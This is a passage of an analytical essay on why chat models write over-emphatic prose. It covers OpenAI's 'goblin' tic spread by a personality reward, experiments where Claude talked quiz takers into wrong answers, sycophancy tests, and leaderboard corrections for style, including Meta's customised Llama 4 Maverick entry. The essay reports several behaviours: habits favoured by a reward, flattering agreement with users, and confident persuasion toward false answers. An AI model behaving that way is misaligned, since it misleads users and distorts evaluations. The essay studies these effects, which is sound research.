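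The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the tuned version used none, so Meta's tuning appears to have removed them. The base version's rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten samples, which would contain roughly five dashes in total if they were about as long as the essays. The tuned version's rate is more certain because it comes from tens of thousands of words.

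Freeburg attributes both the high rates and the zero to RLHF. This is an inference from comparing companies, which may also differ in their training text and example answers. It is consistent with the calculation, since a slight dislike among raters could reduce a device from 20 per cent of answers to 3. But RLHF could cause either an increase or a decrease, so the theory cannot be used to predict which until someone measures what the raters prefer. A proper test would have raters choose between versions of a text with and without em dashes, then train a model on their choices and check whether its use of em dashes changed in the direction and by the amount the formula predicts.

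Developers can also change a model's style deliberately. Freeburg cites a public statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI had adjusted the number of em dashes in ChatGPT's answers in response to users' preferences. A low rate of em dashes in a finished model may therefore result from a correction late in training, and be weak evidence of what the earlier stages did.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) uses internal records to trace a rewarded habit through training. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's metaphors and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.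 These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and a second investigation found where they clustered. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one of the options was "Nerdy". Its instructions described an enthusiastic mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Per answer, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest:

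(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions explained only part of the difference. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for answers that suited the personality. Investigators compared answers from this training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words. The company had wanted playfulness, and creature metaphors counted as playful under the reward.

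OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread to other answers. People who had never chosen the Nerdy personality could therefore also see an occasional mention of the creatures. During training, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, though they started from a much lower level without them.

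OpenAI thinks that recycled text then strengthened the habit. Developers can use answers a model generated in one round of training as examples in another. If high-scoring answers mention goblins too often, a model that learns from them will produce more mentions of goblins for the next set of examples. When OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

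OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

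The link between the reward and the creatures is well supported, because OpenAI compared scores for answers to the same tasks. The parallel rise in both kinds of answer is good evidence that the habit spread from one to the other. The effect of recycling is harder to judge, because OpenAI doesn't report a comparison between a model trained with the recycled examples and one trained without them, though GPT-5.5's increase fits that explanation.

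Over-intensity could spread in the same way and be much harder to trace. An increase in "goblin" is easy to spot because the word has few uses in an answer about software, but "crucial" and "powerful" have many legitimate uses, so a reward that slightly favoured them might go unnoticed for several generations of models. The Nerdy instructions also told the model to be "passionately enthusiastic" about knowledge. A reward for enthusiasm might well have affected other answers too, but OpenAI published counts only for the creatures.

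Habits may also pass from one company's models to another's through distillation, in which developers train a model on a different model's answers. cmart thinks that even mild distillation from Claude gives a model Claude's voice, and names the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an example. That is one reader's impression, but it describes the same process as the recycled goblins, only between two companies.

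### Writing for other models

In September 2026, Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, answered a question about why Claude Opus 4.6 was the last of the company's models to write well, and the explanation had little to do with raters. According to IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kernion said that Anthropic had focused more on mathematics and code in later models. It had also trained them heavily to write technical explanations for other AI models. Kernion considers this the main cause of the odd style that some users call "Claudeish".

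In this account, a language model has a far larger working memory than a person and picks up subtler cues. If training rewards a model for explanations that are useful to another model, it gains nothing by repeating a definition or spelling out a connection that a person would need, so its prose becomes too dense for human readers. Kernion attributes the problem to the balance of rewards. The more a developer trains a model on mathematics and code, the more the developer must also reward short explanations that people can follow easily.

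Clark and colleagues tested a related idea on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They suspected that pressure to save tokens teaches models to compress their sentences. They trained the model to turn structured descriptions of events into English. Most events had two correct wordings of different lengths, such as a clause with or without an optional "that". Some training runs penalised length and others did not.

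When Clark and colleagues penalised neither length nor drift, the results of repeated runs ranged from no preference for the shorter wording to a complete preference for it. With any length penalty, every run settled on the shorter wording, with the model leaving out "that" more than 98 per cent of the time. Adding a penalty for drift made the change more gradual, as the formula with β would suggest. People are more flexible. For example, they are more likely to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

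The preference also spread to phrases that were not in this training, such as "sure that" and "so that". It spread less readily to unrelated constructions. Clark and colleagues tested four, and only one shifted. The model chose forms like "the library's roof" over "the roof of the library" more often, but only when trained without the drift penalty. As with the goblins, rewarding a habit in one setting changed the model's wording in others, but this time the experimenters controlled the reward.

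They also looked for compression in the writing of 14 models. They counted features that earlier research links to difficult reading, including nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it", and long strings of nouns. Then they translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which tends to replace unusual wording with common wording while keeping the meaning. If a feature became rarer after translation, the model could probably have used easier wording. In the Olmo family, the effects were larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and larger still in the model trained to reason at length. Small Llama models showed little or no effect on several of the measures.

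Their results also fit Kernion's view that Anthropic found a better balance with Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features. Its overall word choice was also closer to human writing, with a divergence of 0.052 compared with 0.064 for Opus 5, according to the Graphite figures that Franzen reports. Kernion had not been so satisfied with a model's writing since Opus 4.6, but did not say that Opus 5.5 was better than Opus 4.6.

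Compression could make some prose more emphatic by accident, although density and emphasis are different problems. Among other features, Clark and colleagues counted lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need living ones, as in "this asymmetry bites". "Bites" is shorter than "causes an issue" and more vivid. All nine of the most advanced models in the study used this pattern more than the human writers did. A reader who saw it in every paragraph might attribute it to a preference for drama, even if training had only favoured brevity.

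A length penalty should discourage many other emphatic devices, however. "Here's what's really going on", for example, uses tokens but conveys almost nothing. Such phrases more likely come from preference training, which has tended to reward longer answers. The two pressures might explain why GPT-5.2 Instant's dating advice was padded with announcements while the prose that cmart attributes to Claude is clipped and full of images. A developer could test this by saving copies of a model after each stage of training and counting the emphatic devices in each one. Clark and colleagues say that studying leading models during training would be the ideal way to identify causes, but they had to use a small model instead.

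## Why readers tire of it

Emphatic wording often works the first time. A friend who calls a restaurant "absolutely worth the trip" will look foolish if the food is bad, so it is reasonable to take that more seriously than "it's quite nice". Psychologists call the tendency to trust confident speakers the confidence heuristic. Complaints about chat models tend to come from people who read model prose every day, while participants in the experiments that favour the models usually read only a little of it.

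### Claude against paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people in the United States answer ten two-choice quiz questions. Some questions were trivia and some were forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a given day. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as Munch's *The Scream* and a non-existent *Ballet of the Swan*.

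A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest discussed each question for two or three minutes with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for either the right answer or a wrong one, chosen at random for each question. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human partners won bonuses of £10, twice the basic fee.

| Partner argued for | Quiz takers followed Claude | Quiz takers followed a person |
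|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% |

People who worked alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4 per cent when a human partner argued for the wrong answer, and to 55.1 per cent when Claude did. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 beat the first experiment's human partners only at arguing for wrong answers.

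Liu and colleagues then looked for wording features that might explain Claude's lead. Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers (words such as "completely" and "totally") per 100 words than the human partners did. It also used 0.60 fewer hedges and 0.46 fewer boosters, such as "very" and "highly", per 100 words. The booster count is the least reliable because the list includes "so", "right" and "well", which people use in chat for many other purposes.

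A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate feature by multiplying the change in that feature by its association with the outcome. Here, the change was the 0.15 extra maximizers per 100 words that came with Claude. Each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with about ten percentage points more compliance, so the extra maximizers accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's 7.6-point lead. When the analysis also included message length, sentiment, boosters and hedges, only maximizers had a statistically significant indirect effect.

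This is weak evidence that the maximizers themselves persuaded anyone. The study randomised who talked to Claude but not the words used, and a partner who writes "totally" may differ in other ways from one who doesn't. The difference is also tiny. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, or 700 per quiz, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words is about one extra per person. The maximizers seem more likely to be a sign of a generally assertive manner, a possibility Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

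Their list of eight maximizers also leaves out "definitely", although they give it as an example of one. In a sample conversation, Claude used "definitely" three times while arguing that New Zealand lies south-east of Australia, so the count may understate how certain Claude sounded. But DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall, so sounding certain is not enough to persuade people.

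### Blind comparisons of fiction

When readers compare a person's passage with a model's without knowing who wrote which, they often choose the model's. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of the same styles, including a sonnet and a version in Cockney. Then 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style.

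| What readers saw | Chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| No information about the author | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

Without labels, readers slightly favoured GPT-4. The 13.7-percentage-point gap between swapped and correct labels measures how much they favoured whatever they believed a person had written. But the question was about matching a style, so a reader might choose the passage with the most obvious signs of Cockney without wanting to read more of it.

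*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also compared how college-educated general readers and readers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training in creative writing judged quality. When the models worked only from a prompt, the general readers preferred the models' excerpts to those of expert human writers (odds ratio 1.82, where 1 means no preference), but the MFA readers did not. After the researchers trained the models further on books, both groups preferred the models' writing. The estimated chance of choosing it for quality was 70 per cent for a general reader and 58 per cent for an MFA reader.

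Both studies used short passages, so their readers were in much the same position as the raters who see one answer at a time during training. The results are compatible with the complaints if the prose seems worse the more of it people read, or if the people who complain differ from those who took part. There are at least five explanations.

### Lost signal

In 1933 the German psychologist Hedwig von Restorff gave people lists to learn in which one item was unlike the others, such as a number among nonsense syllables. They remembered the odd item better than a similar item in a list where everything was alike. This is now called the isolation effect. It occurred even when the odd item came near the start, before anyone could have expected another syllable, so the item was memorable because of the rest of the list, not just because it was a surprise.

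Over-emphatic prose removes that advantage, as it did for the broken lift in the library notice. It also wastes a little of a reader's effort each time they slow down at "crucially" and find an ordinary remark. After several such disappointments, it is sensible for them to start skipping the emphatic words. Once they do, the writer has no way left to mark an important point.

A list of syllables is very different from an article, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether readers miss the main point of an over-emphatic answer. The anecdotes are consistent with that idea, though. In *Model Style Is So Cringe*, a teacher's essay about model prose, one student tells another that "models emphasize everything". The post *Don't Let LLMs Write for You* complains that the bold and italics "feel desperate", which suggests that some readers see constant emphasis as begging for attention.

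Plain text can also fail to show readers what matters. Breck (2026), in *I Don’t Want to Read What You Didn’t Write*, describes AI-written summaries of software changes that list everything altered, split, merged or left alone. The summaries left Breck asking why anyone was doing the work, how risky it was and "What should I pay attention to?" Nothing in that description is over-emphatic. Difficulty finding what matters can therefore explain why readers find a text hard to use, but not why they find superlatives more annoying than a flat list.

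### Repetition

Repeating a message often makes people like it more at first, and then less. In experiments by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, published in 1979, students heard the same argument one, three or five times. With more repetition, their agreement rose and then fell, while their objections fell and then rose. A likely reason is that the early repetitions help people understand the argument, and the later ones lead them to look for flaws in it.

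Advertisers call the later decline wear-out. Susanne Schmidt and Martin Eisend combined many advertising experiments in a 2015 analysis and found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. Recall did not peak within the range they studied. People can therefore tire of an advertisement they still remember well.

These experiments repeated the content, whereas a chat model repeats its phrasing while the content changes. The new content could delay the boredom. But a programmer can read model prose all day, while a television viewer may see an advertisement a few times a week. In *I Think I Have LLM Burnout*, Scollon (2026) describes spending hours a day with language models for about a year and starting to dread their output. Scollon lists habits such as "emphatic, staccato fragments" and too many emoji, and says that none would be a problem alone. The list also includes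 false assumptions and invented facts, so some of the weariness may come from correcting mistakes.

The persuasion experiment has the same complication. Claude became less persuasive within half an hour, but this seems to be mainly because quiz takers learned that it could sound sure and be wrong. Its lead over the human partners was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The human partners stayed equally persuasive throughout. Claude's decline was statistically significant only when it argued for wrong answers. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6 per cent to 60.5 per cent after a quiz taker had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it.

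Liu and colleagues also had a later Claude model count repetitive turns of phrase. The average was 5.3 in Claude's side of a quiz and 3.1 in a human partner's. But Claude had written nearly five times as many words, so there was far more text in which to find repetition. A fairer comparison would use samples of equal length.

### One voice everywhere

In July 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that the models' prose is fine but too common. On this view, readers would tire of any author whose writing filled their inbox, search results and colleagues' reports. Because so many people use the same few models, a plainer style would eventually become just as tiresome.

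The em dash gives this argument some support. A student in *Model Style Is So Cringe* says that models have ruined em dashes, but by Freeburg's counts, even GPT-4.1 uses them at a rate within the range of published human essays. Since some human writers use them more often, the irritation probably comes from what readers associate with the mark. Readers in the Queneau experiment likewise found the same passages less attractive when labels led them to think a machine had written them.

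Readers also judge model prose from a biased sample. They notice it when it has the familiar habits, and may take the rest for human writing. Someone who reads a hundred AI-written articles and recognises only the worst thirty will judge the style by those thirty and think poorly of it.

Readers do not tire equally of everything models overuse. They complain about phrases that draw attention to themselves, but few complain about neutral ones such as "in addition". Repeated exposure may be what tires readers, but they seem to tire of emphatic devices after less of it.

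Some of the irritation also arises within a single text. Scott Alexander's complaint about the crowded images in the OpenAI story would apply equally to someone who had never read another story by a model. A better test of roon and Ball's argument would be to give over-emphatic articles to people who have hardly ever used a chatbot. If they enjoyed the articles as much as plain ones, and kept enjoying them, the argument would be much stronger.

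### Taste

In the Astral Codex Ten post that builds on nostalgebraist's "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", Alexander offers his own explanation, a theory of bad taste. Some artistic effects are easy to produce and please almost everyone at first, but people with long experience of the form have seen them too often. Alexander therefore considers it bad taste to overuse them. Artists with good taste avoid them, which leaves room for subtler patterns.

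Alexander's examples come from living with toddlers, who love rainbow colours, smiling animals, sweet juice and a very cheerful song about a train. Like someone making a poster for toddlers, a model trained on the choices of inexperienced raters learns effects that impress quickly and fit a simple recipe. Alexander sees the same pressure in the Kenyan school examinations that one writer blames for a style resembling ChatGPT's. Pupils learned to open with a proverb and to write that people "stride purposefully" instead of walk.

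The best evidence for this theory is that general readers preferred the prompted models' writing and MFA readers did not. After the models received further training, the detector Pangram flagged only 3 per cent of their excerpts, down from 97 per cent, and the MFA readers then preferred the models' writing too. This suggests that they had objected to a recognisable style and not to machine writing as such. However, MFA readers might also have seen more AI-generated prose, perhaps in workshops, and their teachers may have taught them to dislike certain effects. The comparison cannot separate this exposure or teaching from long experience of fiction.

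Alexander also attributes the easy effects partly to the small size of the models that nostalgebraist discussed. If that were the main cause, the problem should fade as models improve. But Graphite's scores for mannered prose rose between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 5, then fell with Opus 5.5.

The theory explains why experienced readers tire first, but it doesn't show that their judgment is better, and Alexander doubts that it always is. If connoisseurs rejected every easy pleasure and then every moderately difficult one, almost nobody would enjoy anything, and he suspects his daughter gets more joy from the train song than he has ever had from music. A company whose users mostly ask one question a week might reasonably decide that they like the easy effects, though its heaviest users would be worse off.

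### Thin content

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks complaints about phrasing miss the main problem. *Model Style Is So Cringe* quotes him as saying that the real sign of AI writing is "the hollowness", by which he means polished prose with fairly mundane ideas. He finds the familiar phrases mildly annoying, but hollow writing makes him feel that the writer is wasting his time. *Don't Let LLMs Write for You* adds that readers who recognise the style will assume there is no good idea underneath, and may not look for one.

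Over-intensity is related to hollowness because whether wording is too strong depends on how much the content can justify. The essay on model style gives the example of a student who wrote about medical ethics and "pairing ethical reflection with actionable policy pathways". The phrase sounds important but leaves out who should do what. The essay contrasts it with a sentence stating that a clinic failed its patients by discharging them without translation support. "Failed" is a strong word, but the detail about the discharge gives the reader a reason to accept it.

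The two versions of the library notice contain the same facts, yet one is much more tiring, so thin content cannot be the whole explanation. Text can also be tiring when it has plenty of information. The design documents that Breck calls "unreadable" describe software that already works in exhausting detail, but they lack context and perspective, such as the reasons for a choice. A model that had only the finished code might have been unable to supply them.

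### Difficult sentences are a separate problem

Readers can also tire because the sentences are hard work. Clark and colleagues, whose October 2026 study linked compressed prose to training that rewards brevity, open their paper with a parody. In it, a convoluted sentence is "quietly eating its own reader-patience budget". That phrase stacks three nouns and gives a sentence an appetite. Earlier experiments on reading suggest why such constructions are difficult:

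- A stack of nouns can be ambiguous, as in the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", where the squad may be helping the victim or the dog.
- A verb that normally needs a living subject can make readers go back and reinterpret the sentence when its subject is a thing.
- When related words are far apart, readers have to hold the first in memory until they reach the second.

Clark and colleagues compared the models' chat with film subtitles, their coding responses with text from a question-and-answer site, and their essays with student essays. All nine of the most advanced models used more rare word sequences than the human writers. When translated into another language and back, the models' sentences changed less in single essays than in long conversations. Clark and colleagues speculate that models may compress their writing more as a conversation goes on.

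Their subject is density, which can vary independently of emphasis. An invented announcement about a bus shows the difference:

| | Easy to read | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | The bus to the hospital no longer stops at the school. | School-stop hospital bus service has ended. |
| **Emphatic** | The bus to the hospital has completely stopped calling at the school, and this really matters. | School-stop hospital bus service is utterly dead. |

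An editor could fix the dense plain sentence by adding a few small words. The easy emphatic one needs some taken out.

Clark and colleagues counted constructions and did not test readers, so their study shows that models use more of the features that earlier research found difficult, but not how tiring people find the resulting text. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) offers the plausible opinion that one such flourish is refreshing but a constant stream is tiresome.

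Clark and colleagues suggest that readers could get used to unfamiliar constructions, which would make dense prose easier to read with practice. Emphatic prose, however, should become more tiring as people read more of it, if repetition is what makes it tiring.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about when readers will tire:

| Explanation | In the first text | After many texts |
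|---|---|---|
| Lost signal | Yes | Yes, and readers may learn to skip emphatic words |
| Repetition | Only if the text repeats its devices | Yes, increasingly |
| One voice everywhere | No | Yes |
| Taste | Yes, for experienced readers | Others start to tire as they gain experience |
| Thin content | Yes | Yes |
| Density | Yes | Perhaps less, with practice |

Only the overexposure argument depends on the reader having seen many texts. Someone reading a chat model's answer for the first time should be able to notice lost signal, thin content and density. Several explanations may be correct at once, but an experiment could estimate how much each contributes.

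Researchers could recruit daily chatbot users and people who hardly ever use one, and ask everyone how much they read. Each participant would receive a short practical article every day for ten days, always in the same style. Every article would contain one fact that mattered much more than the rest, like the broken lift. There would be four styles:

1. plain throughout;
2. plain except for the important fact;
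3. emphatic throughout, with the devices of current chat models;
4. emphatic throughout, with devices that models seldom use, perhaps borrowed from Victorian advertisements.

Half the participants in each group would get articles with useful detail, and half would get articles with little besides the important fact. The sentences would be equally easy to read in all versions, so that density wouldn't affect the comparison. After each article, participants would answer a question about the important fact and say whether they wanted to read more by the same author. Nobody would mention AI, because the Queneau experiment shows how much a label can change people's choices.

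If lost signal matters, readers of either emphatic style should miss the important fact more often than readers of the second style, starting on the first day. If repetition matters, their wish to read more should fall over the ten days, faster than it does for plain prose. If overexposure matters, daily chatbot users should dislike the chat-model style more than the Victorian one on the first day, while the other participants shouldn't. If taste matters, keen readers should dislike both emphatic styles from the start, whether or not they use chatbots. If Narayanan is right, the amount of useful detail should affect people's answers more than the style does.

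The researchers could also borrow a method from *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), which notes that little is known about how readers perceive the changes models make to scientific prose. Its annotators compare pairs of texts for clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement. Separate ratings would be useful here because an emphatic article might seem exciting on the first day and untrustworthy by the tenth.

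Some participants would probably stop reading before the end. The researchers should treat dropping out as a result in itself, because the people who tire most are likely to leave first, and an average of only those who remained would make the prose look less tiring than it was.

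## How it differs from sycophancy, verbosity and overconfidence

People who complain about a chat model's style often mean several faults at once. An answer that opens with "What a brilliant question!" flatters the user, delays the information and uses a stronger adjective than most questions deserve. Researchers have separate tests for flattery, length and misplaced certainty, but a model can do well on all three and still exaggerate the importance of ordinary facts.

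### A test for each fault

| Fault | What varies | What stays fixed | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The opinion the user states | The question and the facts | The answer follows the opinion |
| Verbosity | The number of words | The content | The model uses more words than the content needs |
| Overconfidence | The question | The certainty the model states | Fewer answers are right than the certainty implies |
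| Over-intensity | The size of the fact | The user's opinion, the request and the register | The wording is as forceful for small facts as for large ones |

To test for overconfidence, researchers might collect 100 answers to which a model assigned 90 per cent confidence. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The researchers would then repeat the calculation for other confidence levels and average the gaps, giving more weight to the levels the model used most.

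No standard test of over-intensity seems to exist, so the last row is a proposal. A tester could ask a model to report that a program ran 1 per cent faster, 12 per cent faster or ten times as fast, with everything else the same. The wording should be strongest for the tenfold gain. If the model calls all three results "remarkable", it is over-intense. A model that calls all three "modest" has an equally narrow range but does not exaggerate.

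A test for over-emphasis checks whether an answer's wording changes with the size of the fact it describes, as it should. This is nearly the reverse of a sycophancy test, in which a good answer stays the same when the user's opinion changes.

### One result, five answers

Suppose a programmer asks a chat model to test a new version of a program that sorts records. The old version sorts 100 records a second and the new one sorts 112, so it is 12 per cent faster. The target was 15 per cent, and the programmer mentions that the new version has probably met it. The model has run the test once, on one laptop. Here are a plain answer and four others with one fault each:

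| Fault | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | The new version ran 12% faster in the test, so it missed the 15% target. |
| Sycophancy | The new version ran 12% faster in the test, which is close enough to meet the 15% target. |
| Verbosity | The test compared the speed of the new version with the speed of the old version. The new version was the faster of the two versions, and the difference between them was 12%. The target was 15%. Since 12% is lower than 15%, the new version missed the target. |
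| Overconfidence | The new version ran 12% faster in the test, so it missed the 15% target. There is a 99% chance that every user will see the same gain. |
| Over-intensity | The new version ran a staggering 12% faster in the test, yet catastrophically missed the 15% target. |

The sycophantic answer is short and plain, and on its own it might be lenient rather than sycophantic. A tester could check by asking again, with the programmer now expecting the new version to have missed the target. If the model then agrees that the version missed, it was following the programmer's opinion both times.

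The verbose answer uses 49 words to say what the plain one says in 15. The overconfident answer claims 99 per cent certainty about every user's computer, which one run on one laptop cannot justify, but it contains no intensifiers.

The over-intense answer is only two words longer than the plain one. It contradicts the programmer, gives the right figures and makes no prediction, so it would pass tests for sycophancy, verbosity and overconfidence. But a 12 per cent gain is hardly staggering, and missing a target by three points is rarely a catastrophe. One strong word makes the result sound very good and the other makes it sound very bad, so it is harder to tell whether the result was good. Even if the answer were cut to four words, "No, it missed catastrophically", it would still disagree with the programmer and still be over-intense.

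A fact's importance depends partly on its consequences. If missing the target would cancel a contract, a stronger word than "missed" might be fair, so a good test has to include the stakes.

### How researchers test for sycophancy

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) asked models questions with known answers, first neutrally and then with a remark that the user thought a particular wrong answer was right but was not sure. In other versions, the user suggested the right answer or doubted it. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, by up to 27 per cent.

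In another test, researchers waited for the model to answer and then asked whether it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. The models tested date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the same test can be used on newer ones.

A tester who counts right and wrong answers learns nothing about wording. The over-intense answer about the sorting program would count as correct.

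Wording can affect the results of a third test, in which the model comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a mathematical problem. The user says in one version that they really like the text and in another that they really dislike it, and a second model judges which comments are more positive. "Superb" is more positive than "good", so a model that uses stronger praise when the user likes the text will correctly be rated as more sycophantic. But if the model exaggerates by calling every text superb whatever the user says, its comments will be equally positive in both versions and the test will find no sycophancy.

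### Length-controlled win rates

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) adjusts a popular automatic test for the length of answers. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 requests, and a judge, itself a language model, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so a developer could raise the win rate by making the model wordier.

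The correction starts with an equation that predicts the judge's choices:

log-odds of winning = model effect + length effect + difficulty effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The model effect measures how good the tested model is compared with the baseline. The length effect depends on how much longer the tested model's answer is, and levels off for very large differences. The difficulty effect accounts for requests that favour one of the models. After fitting the equation to the judge's choices, Dubois and colleagues set the length effect to zero and recalculate the win rate, as if both answers had been equally long.

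Suppose, for a typical request, the model effect is 0.2, the length effect is 0.8 and the difficulty effect is zero. The log-odds are 1.0, which gives a win rate of 73 per cent. Without the length effect, the log-odds are 0.2 and the win rate is 55 per cent, so most of this hypothetical model's lead came from writing more.

Dubois and colleagues checked the method by asking the baseline model to be more concise or more verbose. Its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent.

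Length is an imperfect measure of verbosity, since a longer answer may also contain more information. It is a worse measure of emphasis. Controlling for length will remove a little of the advantage an answer gains from wordy claims to be candid, but changing "useful" to "crucial" adds hardly any length.

### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It calculates each model's strength from the votes using the Bradley–Terry formula, which also turns reward scores into predicted preferences. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction called style control.

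Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. They add style to the formula alongside the strengths of the two models:

P(left answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(left strength − right strength + style effects))

The style effects come from four differences between the answers: their length in tokens and their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The difference in length is a proportion:

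(left length − right length) / (left length + right length)

The difference in length divided by the combined length is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and about 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. A statistical program then finds the model strengths and style effects that best predict the votes. The style-controlled ranking uses only the model strengths.

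Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues caution that length and quality may share a cause. For example, a model that explains its reasoning may write a longer and better answer, and the correction would then remove some credit it deserves.

Bold type is the only one of the four features that measures emphasis, and it measures only visual emphasis. If two answers have 300 tokens each and the same formatting, all four differences are zero. If one answer called everything staggering and voters preferred it for that reason, the formula would treat the preference as evidence that the model that wrote it was stronger.

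Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. In August 2025, however, Arena found that style had different effects in search and made the search ranking without style control the default while it studied them.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to late October 2026, has no entry that adds tone, emoji or emphatic wording to the controls. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two other influences on votes, a bias towards the answer on the left and the advantage a model gets when its own company's model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena could add a term for intensifiers per 1,000 words in the same way, but it would measure only the average level of emphasis, not its range.

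Arena's competitor SEAL Showdown also doesn't appear to control for wording. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists controls for response length, Markdown formatting and loading time.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the effect of tone

In April 2025 Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an experimental chat version had reached second place on Arena. The downloadable version was a different model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, and readers noticed that its answers were long and excited, with many emoji. When Arena later ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

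The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap of 30 places does not measure how much voters liked the excitement. Later that month Arena tested the effect of tone more directly. It had a Gemini model label answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, then added those labels and emoji counts to the style controls. "Very positive" meant "extremely enthusiastic, excited, highly encouraging, very cheerful", and "neutral" meant calm and factual with minimal emotion.

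With the extra controls, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. A positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena left formatting out of the calculation. In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, more than the 55 per cent that was enough to spread a habit in the earlier training calculation.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time. Arena's explanation is that some users ask a model to "roast" them and are pleased when it does. A preference for forceful wording in either direction would explain why both extremes did well, but Arena's explanation for the negative answers is simpler.

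This is the closest thing to a published test of emphasis, but it has two weaknesses. Arena did not assign the tones, so the models that wrote enthusiastically may also have given better answers. The labels also combine whether a feeling is positive or negative with how strong it is. An article that calls every step "crucial" and every change "fundamental" could have no detectable mood, so the labelling model might reasonably mark it as neutral.

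Arena wrote that it would soon add the tone control to every leaderboard category. The changelog does not list this addition, but the log starts about three months after the announcement, so an earlier addition would not appear in it.

Arena has tightened its submission rules. Its policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. This prevents a repeat of the Maverick switch, but a company can still top the ranking with an over-intense model as long as it releases that same model.

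Developers may also test several unreleased variants privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 before launching Llama 4. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of that paper's figures, including the share of open models on the leaderboard. A company that picks the variant with the most votes selects for what people enjoy in a single answer, even if it does no further training.

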